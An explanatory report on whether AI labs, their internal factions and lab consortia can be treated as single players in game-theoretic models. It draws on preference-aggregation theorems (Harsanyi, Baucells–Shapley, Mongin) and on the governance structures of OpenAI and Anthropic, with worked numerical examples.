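# When an AI lab or a group of labs can be modelled as a single player

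## What it means to treat an organisation as one player

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and every model in it starts with a list of players. In work on AI governance, each AI company or state is usually one player. Suppose a government is bargaining with an AI lab over outside audits, in which inspectors from another organisation would test the lab's AI models before release. The obvious model has two players, the government and the lab. But the lab has a board that can dismiss the chief executive, managers who run it day to day, investors who want a return, staff who could leave, and a cloud company that supplies computing power and may own shares. These groups probably want different things from the audit, so it is unclear whether the lab should be modelled as one player or five.

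A player is anything that a model treats as making one choice in pursuit of one set of goals, whether a person, a firm or an alliance. The mathematics is the same for all of them. A strategy is a player's full plan of action, including its response to anything it might see the others do. Utility is a number that the modeller assigns to each outcome for each player, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. Under uncertainty, the player picks the strategy with the highest probability-weighted average utility. A Nash equilibrium (or just equilibrium) is a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. If two labs are each willing to accept audits only when the other does, there are two equilibria, one in which both accept and one in which both refuse, and the labs can get stuck in the one that both like less.

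Some models also let players form coalitions, which are sets of players who act together. Utility is transferable if the members of a coalition can pass it among themselves one for one, usually as money, so that they can divide the coalition's total however they like. This is a fair description of two investors, but a poor one of a director who thinks an AI model is dangerous and would not count money as compensation.

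In this report, a group is any set of people, factions or labs that a modeller might treat as one player. The parties inside it are its members, and the other players in the game are outsiders. A faction is a part of one lab, such as the board or the staff, that has its own goals and some power over the lab's decisions. A consortium is a set of labs that act jointly under an agreement.

### Three conditions inside "one player"

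Modelling a group as one player involves three assumptions, and some can hold while others fail. Consistency means that the group ranks its options in a coherent order. A lab fails this condition if it prefers limited audits to none, full audits to limited ones, and no audits to full ones. Execution means that the members carry out what the group decides. Replacement means that a modeller can replace the members with one player and still predict the same results for outsiders.

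An invented lab has three factions (founders, staff and a cloud partner) and decides by majority vote. An audit would cost the founders $1 million, the staff $2 million, and the cloud partner, whose servers the auditors want to see, $9 million. The government offers compensation, which the lab's charter splits equally among the three. Any offer above $6 million gives each faction more than $2 million, so the founders and the staff vote yes and the audit goes ahead. The lab's choices are consistent because the staff's cost lies between the other two, so the majority always sides with the staff. A single owner who bore all the costs and collected all the money would lose $12 million from the audit and turn down any offer below that. The lab is therefore consistent, but a model can't replace its factions with this owner, because doing so doubles the price of the audit.

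A modeller could repair this by giving the single player three times the staff's cost instead of the lab's total. But the modeller would have to look inside the lab to learn whose cost to use, and the repair stops working once the government can pay factions separately, because a little over $1 million to the founders and a little over $2 million to the staff would buy the same two votes for about half the price. Execution can also fail in this lab, because the cloud partner lost the vote but still runs the servers. If it is slow to let the auditors in, the government will have a signed agreement but no audit.

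Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turned something close to the replacement condition into a formal test. The modeller builds a detailed model, in which every member is a player, and a coarse one, in which the group is a single player. The modeller then changes something in the detailed model, such as the members' tastes, translates that change into the coarse model, and solves both for equilibrium. The two models should give the same outcome for every change the modeller wants to ask about. The test uses changes because a single-player model can be fitted to any behaviour already observed, since any behaviour is rational for a player who is indifferent between all outcomes.

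The researchers tried an approximate version of the test on five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and a citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is the country's own pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. The researchers lowered *a*, the taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and checked whether a model with countries as players predicted the new pollution levels better than a forecast of no change. When each country used median voting, the country model's error was 0.142, against 1.248 for the no-change forecast. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme, in which voters state what each option is worth to them and pay for the losses their votes cause to others, the errors were 0.062 and 1.254. When each country let a randomly drawn citizen decide, the country model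 did worse than the no-change forecast, 5.077 against 4.645. So whether a country was worth treating as a player depended on the voting rule. The researchers present this as a proof of concept, and the set-up favours the single-player model because countries get a utility function of the same shape as their citizens' and a neural network learns the translation between the two levels.

The single player's goal may also be one that no member has. In actor-critic algorithms, a family of machine-learning systems, a critic learns to predict reward and an actor picks whatever the critic scores highly. Neither part maximises reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove, for a simple one-step case, that the two together pass the test for a single agent that does. By the same logic, surveying what a lab's factions want would not be enough to establish the goal of the lab as a whole.

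### The unitary state and its critics

The single-player model is older than AI. Scholars of international relations have long treated a government as a unitary actor, a single decision-maker pursuing a national interest. The best-known challenge came from the political scientist Graham Allison, in a 1969 article and then in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a book on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Allison explained the crisis in three ways. In Model I, the rational actor model, each government is a single decision-maker, and its actions are explained by the goals they served. On this account, the Soviets placed missiles in Cuba mainly to shift the nuclear balance. In Model II, a government is a set of organisations that run on routines. The Soviets built their missile sites in a characteristic pattern, which on this view may reflect the builders' usual practice rather than any decision. In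 Model III, policy results from bargaining among officials with conflicting goals.

In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) suspected that many readers of Allison's book had concluded that unitary models could not explain the Cuban missile crisis. They thought this conclusion was wrong because Allison had tested a weak version of such a model. His Model I tends to include only one goal, covers a single moment, and leaves out uncertainty. It also leaves out the other side's response, which is a strange omission for a superpower crisis.

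To show what a better version could do, they sketched a game in which the United States inspects Cuba closely or casually and the Soviet Union installs missiles or holds back. If the Americans inspect closely, the Soviets prefer to hold back. If the Soviets hold back, the Americans prefer casual inspection, which takes fewer resources. The Soviets then prefer to install missiles, which makes the Americans want to inspect closely again, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, and with the American payoffs in the example, the Soviets install missiles three times in five. An analyst who watched Moscow hold back one month and install the next might infer a struggle inside the Kremlin, even though the Soviet Union in this game is a single player with no internal conflict.

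Bendor and Hammond replied on logic and mostly left the historical evidence alone, so their reply does not show that either government really was one player. But it does raise the standard of proof, because a puzzling decision counts against the single-player model only if a decent version of that model, with several goals, uncertainty and a thinking opponent, fails to explain it. They also separated how many actors there are from whether their goals conflict, two questions that Allison had blurred. Officials who agree on everything can still fail to coordinate, and so carry out a decision badly.

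The main argument for treating an organisation as one player is that it keeps the model simple. Bendor and Hammond say the assumption saves scholars' effort for the relations between nations. A game with two players and two options each has four outcomes, so the modeller must supply eight payoffs. If each player is split into five factions with two options each, there are 1,024 outcomes and 10,240 payoffs, nearly all of them guesses. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each race or pause. Their model needs only a handful of quantities, and they can map every combination of them onto one of four kinds of outcome. They defend the choice of two players by pointing to how few states have the computing power and talent for the race. That is a reason to leave out the smaller powers, but treating each of the two states as a unit needs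 a separate reason.

Treating an organisation as one player also predicts well when its internal conflict does not affect the choice. In the invented lab, the three-faction and single-owner models give different predictions only for offers between $6 million and $12 million. Both predict a refusal below that range and a deal above it, so a government that plans to offer $30 million does not need to model the factions.

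### Who holds which powers inside a lab

How often a real lab falls into that disputed range depends partly on who can make which decisions. In an ordinary start-up, investors have a lot of power. According to Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, venture capital firms usually receive board seats and preferred shares, and often hold most of the votes between them. Through the board, they can hire and fire managers and approve the budget. OpenAI and Anthropic have both departed from this pattern, in different ways.

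The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the company that develops and sells the models, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When this arrangement took effect in October 2025, the foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%. The foundation's control doesn't depend on how many shares it owns. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that a special class of stock would leave it in charge of the board even if it sold its whole stake.

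Release decisions follow a different process. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked for a delay. Most directors sit on both the foundation's and the company's boards, so the two organisations are far from separate. Exceptions include Kolter and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom the foundation appointed in September 2026 as one of its directors and as a non-voting observer at the company.

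OpenAI's goals also depend on the issue. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general secured, the company's directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests on safety and security issues, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains, though they may on other issues. A modeller who wants one utility function for OpenAI therefore has to know whether an audit counts as a safety and security issue, and Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI has never published how it decides which issues count.

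Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026, divides power between a trust and its founders. Stokel-Walker writes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that they cast those votes as a block after a majority vote among themselves, so the founders are themselves a group with a decision rule. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that public investors get one vote per share, employees other than the founders vote on limited matters through their own share class, and the class meant for strategic partners has no general vote. The trust cannot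 dismiss the chief executive directly and has to act through the directors it chooses.

Even the count of four directors may overstate the trust's power. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust chooses three directors alone and nominates a fourth, who needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control. This is weaker evidence because it is an aggregator's version of a press report, but if it is right, neither the trust nor the founders can fill a majority of the board without the other. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

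Staff and cloud partners cannot appoint a director at either lab, but they have influence over each lab's decisions because they supply labour and computing power that it cannot easily replace. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within a week, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft.

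## When members' goals add up to one utility function

The invented lab ranked its options coherently because the staff's cost happened to lie between those of the founders and the cloud partner. A modeller who wants to give a group one utility function needs a method that depends less on luck. The economist John Harsanyi supplied the standard one in 1955, and later economists worked out how much the group's members must agree for it to work.

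### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi considered choices between lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. He assumed that each member ranks lotteries by expected utility and that the group does the same. He also assumed that the group respects unanimity, so that if every member likes one lottery at least as much as another, the group does too. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities,

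*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ,

plus a constant that makes no difference to any choice. No weight is negative. The proof needs everyone to agree on the probabilities, and the theorem generally fails when they don't.

Members with conflicting goals agree about lotteries more often than one might expect, and under unanimity each agreement restricts the group. *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria* (Baucells and Sarin, 2002) gives an example in which two people, here called Ana and Ben, choose jointly between gambles. Both assign a utility of 0 to $0 and 1 to $1,000. Ana assigns 0.50 to $500, so she is indifferent between $500 for certain and a 50% chance of $1,000. Ben assigns 0.75 to $500, so he would want a 75% chance.

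| | $0 | $200 | $500 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's utility | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Chances in gamble A | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Chances in gamble B | 13% | 75% | 0% | 12% |

Ana and Ben compromise on a joint utility of 0.55 for $500. That is 80% of Ana's utility plus 20% of Ben's, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and their joint utility for $200 has to be 0.24. Suppose they pick 0.32 instead, which also lies between their individual utilities for $200. Their joint utility is then 0.33 for gamble A and 0.36 for gamble B, so the pair chooses B, even though Ana prefers A by 0.30 to 0.27 and Ben prefers it by 0.45 to 0.42. If they use 0.24, their joint utility for B falls to 0.30 and the pair chooses A.

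### What fixes the weights

Harsanyi showed that the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that he did not identify the weights. One reason the weights are hard to identify is that utility has no natural unit. If a modeller doubles all of a safety faction's utilities and halves its weight, the lab's choices stay the same.

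Peitler and Schlag add conditions that determine the weights. The main one is anonymity, which means the group's ranking may depend on what its members want but not on who wants it. Together with limits on which other options may affect a comparison, anonymity leads to a rule that sets each member's utility at 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best, then adds the resulting utilities with equal weights.

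The rule has two versions, because "worst" and "best" can refer to the options now available or to every conceivable one. The choice of version can change the outcome, as in an example that Peitler and Schlag borrow, where a planner chooses for five kindergarten children. One option cures the fifth child of a fatal illness and gives the other four 1,000 toys each. The other lets the fifth child die and gives the other four 1,001 toys each. If the scale covers only these two options, each child's preference counts for exactly 1, so the rule favours the extra toys by four to one. If the scale also covers outcomes in which each of the other children dies, an extra toy counts for almost nothing and the rule favours the cure.

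These conditions describe what an impartial planner should do. A modeller predicting a lab's behaviour has no reason to assume anonymity, since a chief executive's wishes usually count for more than a new engineer's. The weights in a predictive model have to reflect each member's influence, and the modeller has to estimate them from the lab's past choices or its rules.

### Groups that cannot rank every option

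Harsanyi also assumed that the group has complete preferences, meaning that it can rank any two options. This assumption is less plausible for a lab than for a person, because each faction may know exactly what it wants while the lab has no settled view on how much revenue a month of testing is worth.

Economists represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one. The group prefers one option to another only when every function in the set agrees, and otherwise it reserves judgment. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon showed in 2015 that if such a group respects unanimity, each function in its set is still a weighted sum of members' utilities, as Kurata and Nakamura explain in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026). So Harsanyi's sum still applies, but with a range of weights instead of a single set. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without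 continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) also allows for preferences with sudden jumps, such as those of a director who would not accept even the smallest chance of catastrophe for any amount of money. A sum still represents the group's ranking, though the quantities in it can be more complicated than single numbers.

In the extreme case, the range includes every possible set of weights, and the group can rank two options only when all its members agree. Such a lab respects unanimity perfectly but is nothing like a single player. So respect for unanimity does very little by itself to justify a single-player model. Harsanyi's theorem relies mostly on the assumption of completeness, which means that the group can compare any two options.

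Hesitation is also weak evidence of conflict, because members can be undecided themselves. Suppose the safety faction prefers an audit and the other factions can't make up their minds. The ordinary unanimity condition doesn't apply here, so Kurata and Nakamura add another: if no member thinks refusing the audit is at least as good as accepting it, the group must not think so either. They prove that, for every way of picking one utility function from each member's set, the group's set must then contain some weighted sum of those functions. If all the factions are undecided between the same two views of what an audit is worth, the lab must be undecided between them too, whereas the ordinary condition would let it drop one. An outsider who sees this lab hesitate might mistake the shared doubt for a power struggle.

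### Linking members two at a time

*Multiperson utility* (Baucells and Shapley, 2008) finds that it takes surprisingly little agreement to make a group's preferences complete. The paper gives preferences to every coalition within a group, from single members up to the whole group, and assumes completeness only for single members and some pairs.

The extended Pareto rule connects the preferences of different coalitions. If two coalitions share no members and each likes one option at least as much as another, so does their union. If either coalition strictly prefers that option, the union does too. This is stronger than requiring a group to follow its members' unanimous preferences, because it also covers coalitions whose members disagree. Suppose management alone opposes a delay, but management and staff jointly favour one. If the board also wants a delay, the three together must want it.

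To apply the theorem, draw a dot for each member and a line between any two members who, as a pair, can rank any two options. If the lines connect all the dots, the whole group has complete preferences and its utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Connecting *n* members takes only *n* − 1 lines, so a lab with five factions needs complete preferences in only four of its ten pairs. The published abstract describes groups in which every pair has complete preferences, but *Coalition preferences with individual prospects* (Baucells and Samet, 2018) restates the theorem with only the linking pairs. This version is more useful for a lab, where some factions may hardly ever deal with each other.

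The theorem also requires the utilities of any three members to be linearly independent. None of the three can be a weighted combination of the other two, even with negative weights and ignoring additive constants. This excludes two members with identical or exactly opposite goals, and any member whose goals are a compromise between those of two others.

Two members can form a link by agreeing on a single number. Baucells and Sarin describe a marketing department that would pay $10 million to launch a product six months earlier and a research department that would pay only $5 million. If the two settle on $8 million, and each knows its own utilities, that figure determines how they should trade off cost, reliability and everything else. They can choose the figure, but they can't then favour marketing on one issue and research on another. Baucells and Sarin advise showing both departments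 all the consequences before they commit, since one may have given away more than it realised.

### Three factions and their exchange rates

Take a lab with three factions. The safety faction cares only about days of testing before a release, the commercial faction only about revenue, and the research faction only about its share of the lab's computing power. Let the units be one day, $1 million and one percentage point. Safety and commercial settle on weights of 1:2, so as a pair they value $1 million as much as two days of testing. Commercial and research settle on 1:3, so they value a point of computing power at $3 million. The lab's weights are then 1:2:6, and its utility is

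*U* = days of testing + 2 × revenue in $ millions + 6 × points of computing power.

If safety and research can rank every option as a pair, they have to trade at 1:6, or six days of testing for one point of computing power, even if they have never discussed a rate. Suppose they trade at 1:4 instead, and someone proposes three changes in a row.

| Change | Safety (days) | Commercial ($ millions) | Research (points) | Pair in favour |
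|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +45 | 0 | −10 | Safety and research, since 45 is more than 4 × 10 |
| 2 | −46 | +24 | 0 | Safety and commercial, since 2 × 24 is more than 46 |
| 3 | 0 | −25 | +9 | Commercial and research, since 3 × 9 is more than 25 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 | None |

Each change pleases a pair of factions and leaves the remaining one indifferent, so under the extended Pareto rule the lab must approve all three. After all three, every faction has lost one unit of the only thing it cares about, so by the same rule the lab must prefer its starting point. At 1:6, safety and research would have rejected the first change, because ten points would be worth 60 days to them. Baucells and Shapley call the requirement that the rates be consistent a "no arbitrage" condition, and Baucells and Sarin compare it to exchange rates. If the rates between three currencies don't match, a trader can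 exchange them in a circle and profit at the others' expense.

A similar problem arises when a lab changes its weights from issue to issue, as under OpenAI's rule that stockholders' interests don't count on safety issues. Suppose a company with such a rule gives up $4 million for one more day of testing when it classes the matter as safety, but gives up two days of testing for $3 million when it classes the matter as product planning. It ends up with one less day of testing and $1 million less revenue, which neither its safety staff nor its investors wanted. Each decision may be reasonable under the rule, but no single set of weights fits both.

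If commercial and research no longer have an agreed rate, the lab's weights become 1:2:*r*, where *r* could be any positive number. The lab can still rank options that make no difference to research. For example, it would accept $10 million more revenue for 15 fewer days of testing. It can also rank options on which research agrees with the other two, taken as a pair. But the remaining agreements don't determine whether it should give research ten more points of computing power at a cost of $30 million, or how it should rank any other choice in which research gains and that pair loses.

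Partial agreement shrinks this gap. If commercial and research agree that a point is worth between $2 million and $4 million, the lab will buy ten points for less than $20 million and refuse to pay more than $40 million. Its decision is unsettled only at prices in between, so a single-player model still works outside that range, as in the audit example.

The lab's preferences can also be complete when a link is missing, because Baucells and Shapley's condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, a chief executive who values a point at $3 million can complete the lab's ranking while the two factions still disagree. A superior may also help create the link. Baucells and Sarin mention a real decision about a new product in which marketing cared more about an early launch and research cared more about features. The presence of the division's vice president made it much easier for them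 to agree.

### When every faction sits on one line

Linear independence fails in a common picture of AI labs, in which each faction has a place on a line between caution and speed. Suppose all three factions care about the same two things, testing and revenue, and differ only in how much weight they put on revenue. Safety puts 0% on it, research 50% and commercial 100%. Safety and research compromise on 25%, and research and commercial on 75%. Although these compromises link all three factions, the extended Pareto rule allows the lab to put any weight from 25% to 75% on revenue, or never to settle on one.

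The reason is easier to see in a drawing where three independent utilities are the corners of a triangle and a pair's compromise is a point on the side between its two corners. The lab's utility must lie on the line from the safety–research compromise to the commercial corner, and also on the line from the research–commercial compromise to the safety corner. These lines cross at one point, which determines the lab's weights on the three utilities. If the three corners lie on one line, the two lines overlap instead of crossing, and any point in the overlap could be the lab's utility.

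So a modeller who places a lab's factions on one axis can't use Baucells and Shapley's theorem to justify treating them as a single player. The modeller would need another reason, such as a voting rule that always favours the middle faction.

### Committees with members in common

Labs make many decisions in groups of more than two people, such as boards, safety committees and executive teams. Baucells and Samet extended the theorem to coalitions of any size. If several coalitions each have complete preferences, together include everyone, and are all connected by shared members, directly or through other coalitions, then the whole group has complete preferences. In one of their examples, the coalitions {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4}, {3, 5, 6} and {4, 7} are enough for a group of seven, even though member 4 is the only connection between member 7 and everyone else.

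One shared member is enough because a committee with complete preferences fixes its members' weights relative to each other. If Kim counts twice as much as Lee on the safety committee, and Lee counts as much as Max on the executive team, then Kim counts twice as much as Max. The theorem applies to OpenAI's two overlapping boards only if each board can rank every pair of options, and their overlap is no evidence that they can.

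The extension needs a stronger assumption, which Baucells and Samet call individual prospects. For each member, there must be two options such that the member prefers one to the other and everyone else is indifferent between them. Baucells and Samet prove that this is equivalent to the utilities of all the members being linearly independent, not just those of any three. The three-faction lab satisfies the assumption because each faction cares about something that the other two ignore.

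Baucells and Samet show with a counterexample that their result needs the stronger assumption. In their group of four, any three members' utilities are independent, but all four together are not. Members 1 and 2 have complete preferences as a pair, and members 2, 3 and 4 have them as a trio. Although member 2 belongs to both, the whole group's preferences are incomplete.

Such a group can easily arise. If the three-faction lab adds a board that cares about testing, revenue and computing power in its own proportions, the lab has four members but only three concerns. Different sets of weights can then produce the same ranking, and a shared member no longer ties the weights of two committees together. The theorem for pairs still works, since any three of the four members are independent. In general, though, a board whose seven directors differ only in how they weigh four issues can't have individual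 prospects.

All of these theorems assume that each member has complete preferences. A faction such as "the staff" is itself a group, so it can serve as one member only if its own members' goals already add up to a single utility function. Baucells and Sarin's method allows for several levels, in which departments first form their own utilities and their representatives then agree on rates with each other. But the modeller then has to justify the single-player assumption at every level, starting with the people in each department.

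Weights may also shift when members' tastes change. Harsanyi's theorem covers one fixed set of tastes, but a modeller often wants to know what a lab would do if, for example, its staff became more worried about safety. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) shows that if a group follows the extended Pareto rule whatever its members want, each member's weight can depend on who that member is and what that member wants, but not on anyone else's tastes. So if the staff became more worried, their weight might rise or fall, but the ratio between the board's weight and the investors' would stay the same.

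### Objections to adding up utilities

A group with a single weighted utility function ranks its options consistently, but its members may still refuse to carry out its choices, as the cloud partner could in the audit example. The weights also don't have to be fair. A lab that gives one faction a thousand times the weight of the others satisfies the extended Pareto rule as well as one that weights them equally.

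The unfairness is easiest to see when two factions want the same thing. Suppose safety and research are dividing 100 hours of computing time, and each values its last hour as much as its first. If their weights differ at all, the lab gives every hour to the faction with the larger weight. If their weights are equal, the lab is indifferent between all splits, and a trivial saving would be enough reason to leave one faction with nothing. The factions might prefer to toss a coin for the hours, but an expected-utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss between two options to the better option, and whichever faction lost the toss would have a reason to back out.

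Much of this trouble comes from assuming that the last hour is worth as much as the first. If each faction's utility is the square root of its hours and the weights are 1:2, the lab gives the first faction 20 of its 100 hours and the second 80. Even if every hour is worth the same to a faction, both factions may benefit from a rule that gives all the hours to one of them. Suppose an hour is worth 3 to one faction and 1 to the other, and each is equally likely to be the one that values it more. An even split gives each faction an average of 100, while giving all the hours to the faction that values them more gives each an average of 150.

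The weighted sum also has a more general defence. An agreement is efficient if no other agreement would make one member better off without making another worse off. If the members can agree on lotteries as well as definite outcomes, every efficient agreement maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Members who reach an efficient agreement therefore act as if they had adopted a weighted sum, even if they did not intend to.

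This defence is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the members know each other's utilities and will keep their word. Under a weighted sum, a member can gain by exaggerating. Suppose three factions choose between a full audit, a limited audit and no audit by adding up the utilities they report. Safety reports 1, 0.6 and 0, research 1, 0.5 and 0, and commercial 0, 0.7 and 1. The full audit wins with 2.0, against 1.8 for the limited one. If commercial reports 0.95 for the limited audit instead of its true 0.7, the limited audit wins with 2.05. The factions could check reports against past behaviour, but a faction could still act to make its claims true. For example, a safety team that hires only people who would resign over a missed audit really does have more to lose from missing one.

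Trust is a problem too. The most efficient arrangement might be to put one faction in charge and have it consider the others' interests, but once in charge, it would have little reason to keep doing so. Members who foresee this may each keep some power, even if that makes the group's decisions worse overall.

For both reasons, members may prefer to agree on a procedure instead of a utility function. When two children share a cake, one can cut it and the other choose, and neither has to trust what the other says about how much they like cake. The payments in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme also remove the incentive to exaggerate, though the scheme works only if members accept money as compensation. A procedure also covers choices that nobody foresaw, whereas weights that looked fair at the start may later leave one faction with nothing.

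A group that decides by a procedure may be quite predictable without maximising any weighted sum of its members' utilities. To predict its choices, a modeller would have to know the procedure as well as what the members want.

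## When members disagree about probabilities or timing

Harsanyi's theorem and the later theorems about linking pairs and committees all require members to agree on probabilities. But two directors of an AI lab may consider a catastrophe equally bad while one thinks it is ten times as likely as the other does.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) uses a duel to show what can go wrong. Two gentlemen each assign a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. If each is 85% sure that he would win, each expects a utility of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from the duel, so both want to fight.

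If we model the pair as one player who weights their utilities equally, that player refuses the duel at any probability, because the utilities add up to −4 whoever wins. Unequal weights make little difference. Even if the player adopts the first gentleman's 85%, it fights only if it weights his utility more than 41 times as heavily as his opponent's.

### Two impossibility theorems

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that the problem is general. They considered a group that forms a joint probability from its members' probabilities alone and a joint utility from their utilities alone, then maximises expected utility. They also required the group to adopt any probability on which all members agree, and never to pick an option when another would suit everyone better. A group that meets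 these conditions must take its probabilities from one member and ignore everyone else's.

Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar conclusion without requiring the group to combine beliefs and goals separately. He assumed that the members and the group all rank plans by expected utility, and that the group respects unanimity (the Pareto principle). If the group only has to prefer one plan to another when every member strictly does, which is the weak version of the principle, it has to copy either one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. The strong version also requires the group to prefer a plan when some members strictly prefer it and the rest are indifferent, and then no group ranking meets the conditions.

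The algebra behind this is short. As in Harsanyi's theorem, unanimity leads the group to add up its members' expected utilities with fixed weights. With two members, the value to the group of getting outcome *x* in situation *s* is

*w*₁*p*₁(*s*)*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*p*₂(*s*)*u*₂(*x*),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the members' probabilities. But a single expected-utility maximiser has one probability for each situation and one utility for each outcome, so its value has to be a single product, *p*(*s*)*u*(*x*). The sum reduces to a single product if the members share the same probabilities or the same utilities. Otherwise one of the weights has to be zero, and the strong version forbids that because it makes every member's preference count when the others are indifferent.

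The theorem assumes that the members agree on something, such as that one outcome is better than another. It also assumes that their probabilities or utilities are independent, meaning that no member's are a mixture of the others'. With two members, any difference in probabilities is enough for independence. Mongin found that in larger groups a compromise may exist if independence fails.

Baucells and Samet describe the result as a dilemma in which a group must either have no beliefs of its own or sometimes override what all its members want.

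### Agreement for opposite reasons

Some economists think that a group need not follow its members' unanimous preference in cases like the duel. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls unanimity spurious when members prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some want it because they expect a large influx of foreign goods to end a way of life they consider backward. The others want it because they expect only a little extra trade, which will leave their traditions intact. Mongin argues that an organisation willing to pay for the bridge shouldn't treat this unanimity as a reason to build it.

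Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore proposed a weaker Pareto rule. The group must follow its members' unanimous preference between options only when the options' results depend on events to which every member assigns the same probability. They proved that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probability is a weighted sum of its members' probabilities. The two sets of weights can differ, so a lab could defer to its engineers about what will happen and to its board about what to aim for.

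Averaging members' beliefs works better as advice to a group than as a prediction of what it will do. Suppose a lab's commercial faction wants to release a model and expects it to pass an audit, while the safety faction wants to shelve it and expects it to fail. Both may vote to be bound by the audit's result. Their agreement is spurious because it depends on their conflicting expectations, but the lab will probably commit to the audit anyway. A single-player model built on averaged beliefs may predict that it won't.

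Even the weaker rule can mislead a group whose members hold different information. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* gives an example about drawing balls from an urn that also applies to a lab. Suppose the safety and security teams each had a 10% chance of finding a flaw in a model, independently of each other. Each finds one and tells nobody. Each team is now 90% sure that there is exactly one flaw, and the average of their probabilities is also 90%, but anyone who had heard from both would know that there are two. The weaker rule requires the group to go along with such an agreement, and *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) criticises it on these grounds.

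A lab might also keep a set of probabilities instead of settling on one. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes a 2016 result by Danan and colleagues about groups that do this. If such a group follows its members' unanimous preferences whenever they have the same tastes about the outcomes at stake, every probability in its set is a weighted average of the members' probabilities. So if a lab's two directors put the chance of an accident at 5% and 30%, the lab may be undecided within that range, but it can't act as if the chance were 50%.

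### Averaging beliefs when news arrives

A single player is also supposed to update its beliefs consistently when it learns something. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) uses a new version of the duel to show that a group with averaged beliefs doesn't do this. The first gentleman thinks there is an 85% chance that he is stronger, a 5% chance that the second is stronger, and a 10% chance that the second has a better weapon. The second gentleman gives these possibilities probabilities of 15%, 15% and 70%. Then both learn that the weapons are equal.

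If the group averages the two men's beliefs and then updates on the news, it gives the first gentleman an 83% chance of winning. If each man updates before the group averages their beliefs, it gives him a 72% chance. With the utilities in Dietrich's example, the group fights in the first case and refuses in the second. A group like this can't carry out its own plans, and others can exploit it with a series of bets that it is sure to lose overall.

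The problem disappears if the group uses a geometric average, also called logarithmic pooling. The group raises each member's probability for a situation to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so they add up to 100%. In the duel this gives about 80% in either order. Dietrich proves that, when there are at least three possible situations, a group that updates consistently must combine utilities by a weighted sum and probabilities by a geometric average. His theorem also assumes that small changes in members' preferences never make the group's preferences jump, and that the group respects unanimity when its members share all their beliefs. So a fully rational group is possible, but it may still refuse a duel that both its members want.

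*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) examines when every member of a group gains from logarithmic pooling. It models each member as a set of probabilities that represents both what the member expects and what it favours. A member's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. A member gains from joining the group if its average welfare is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own.

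With two possible outcomes, two members who disagree about the probabilities can't both gain. A member who gives an outcome a probability above 50% gains only if the group gives it a higher one, and the group's probability always lies between the members' probabilities. If the members give an outcome 60% and 80%, the first gains and the second loses.

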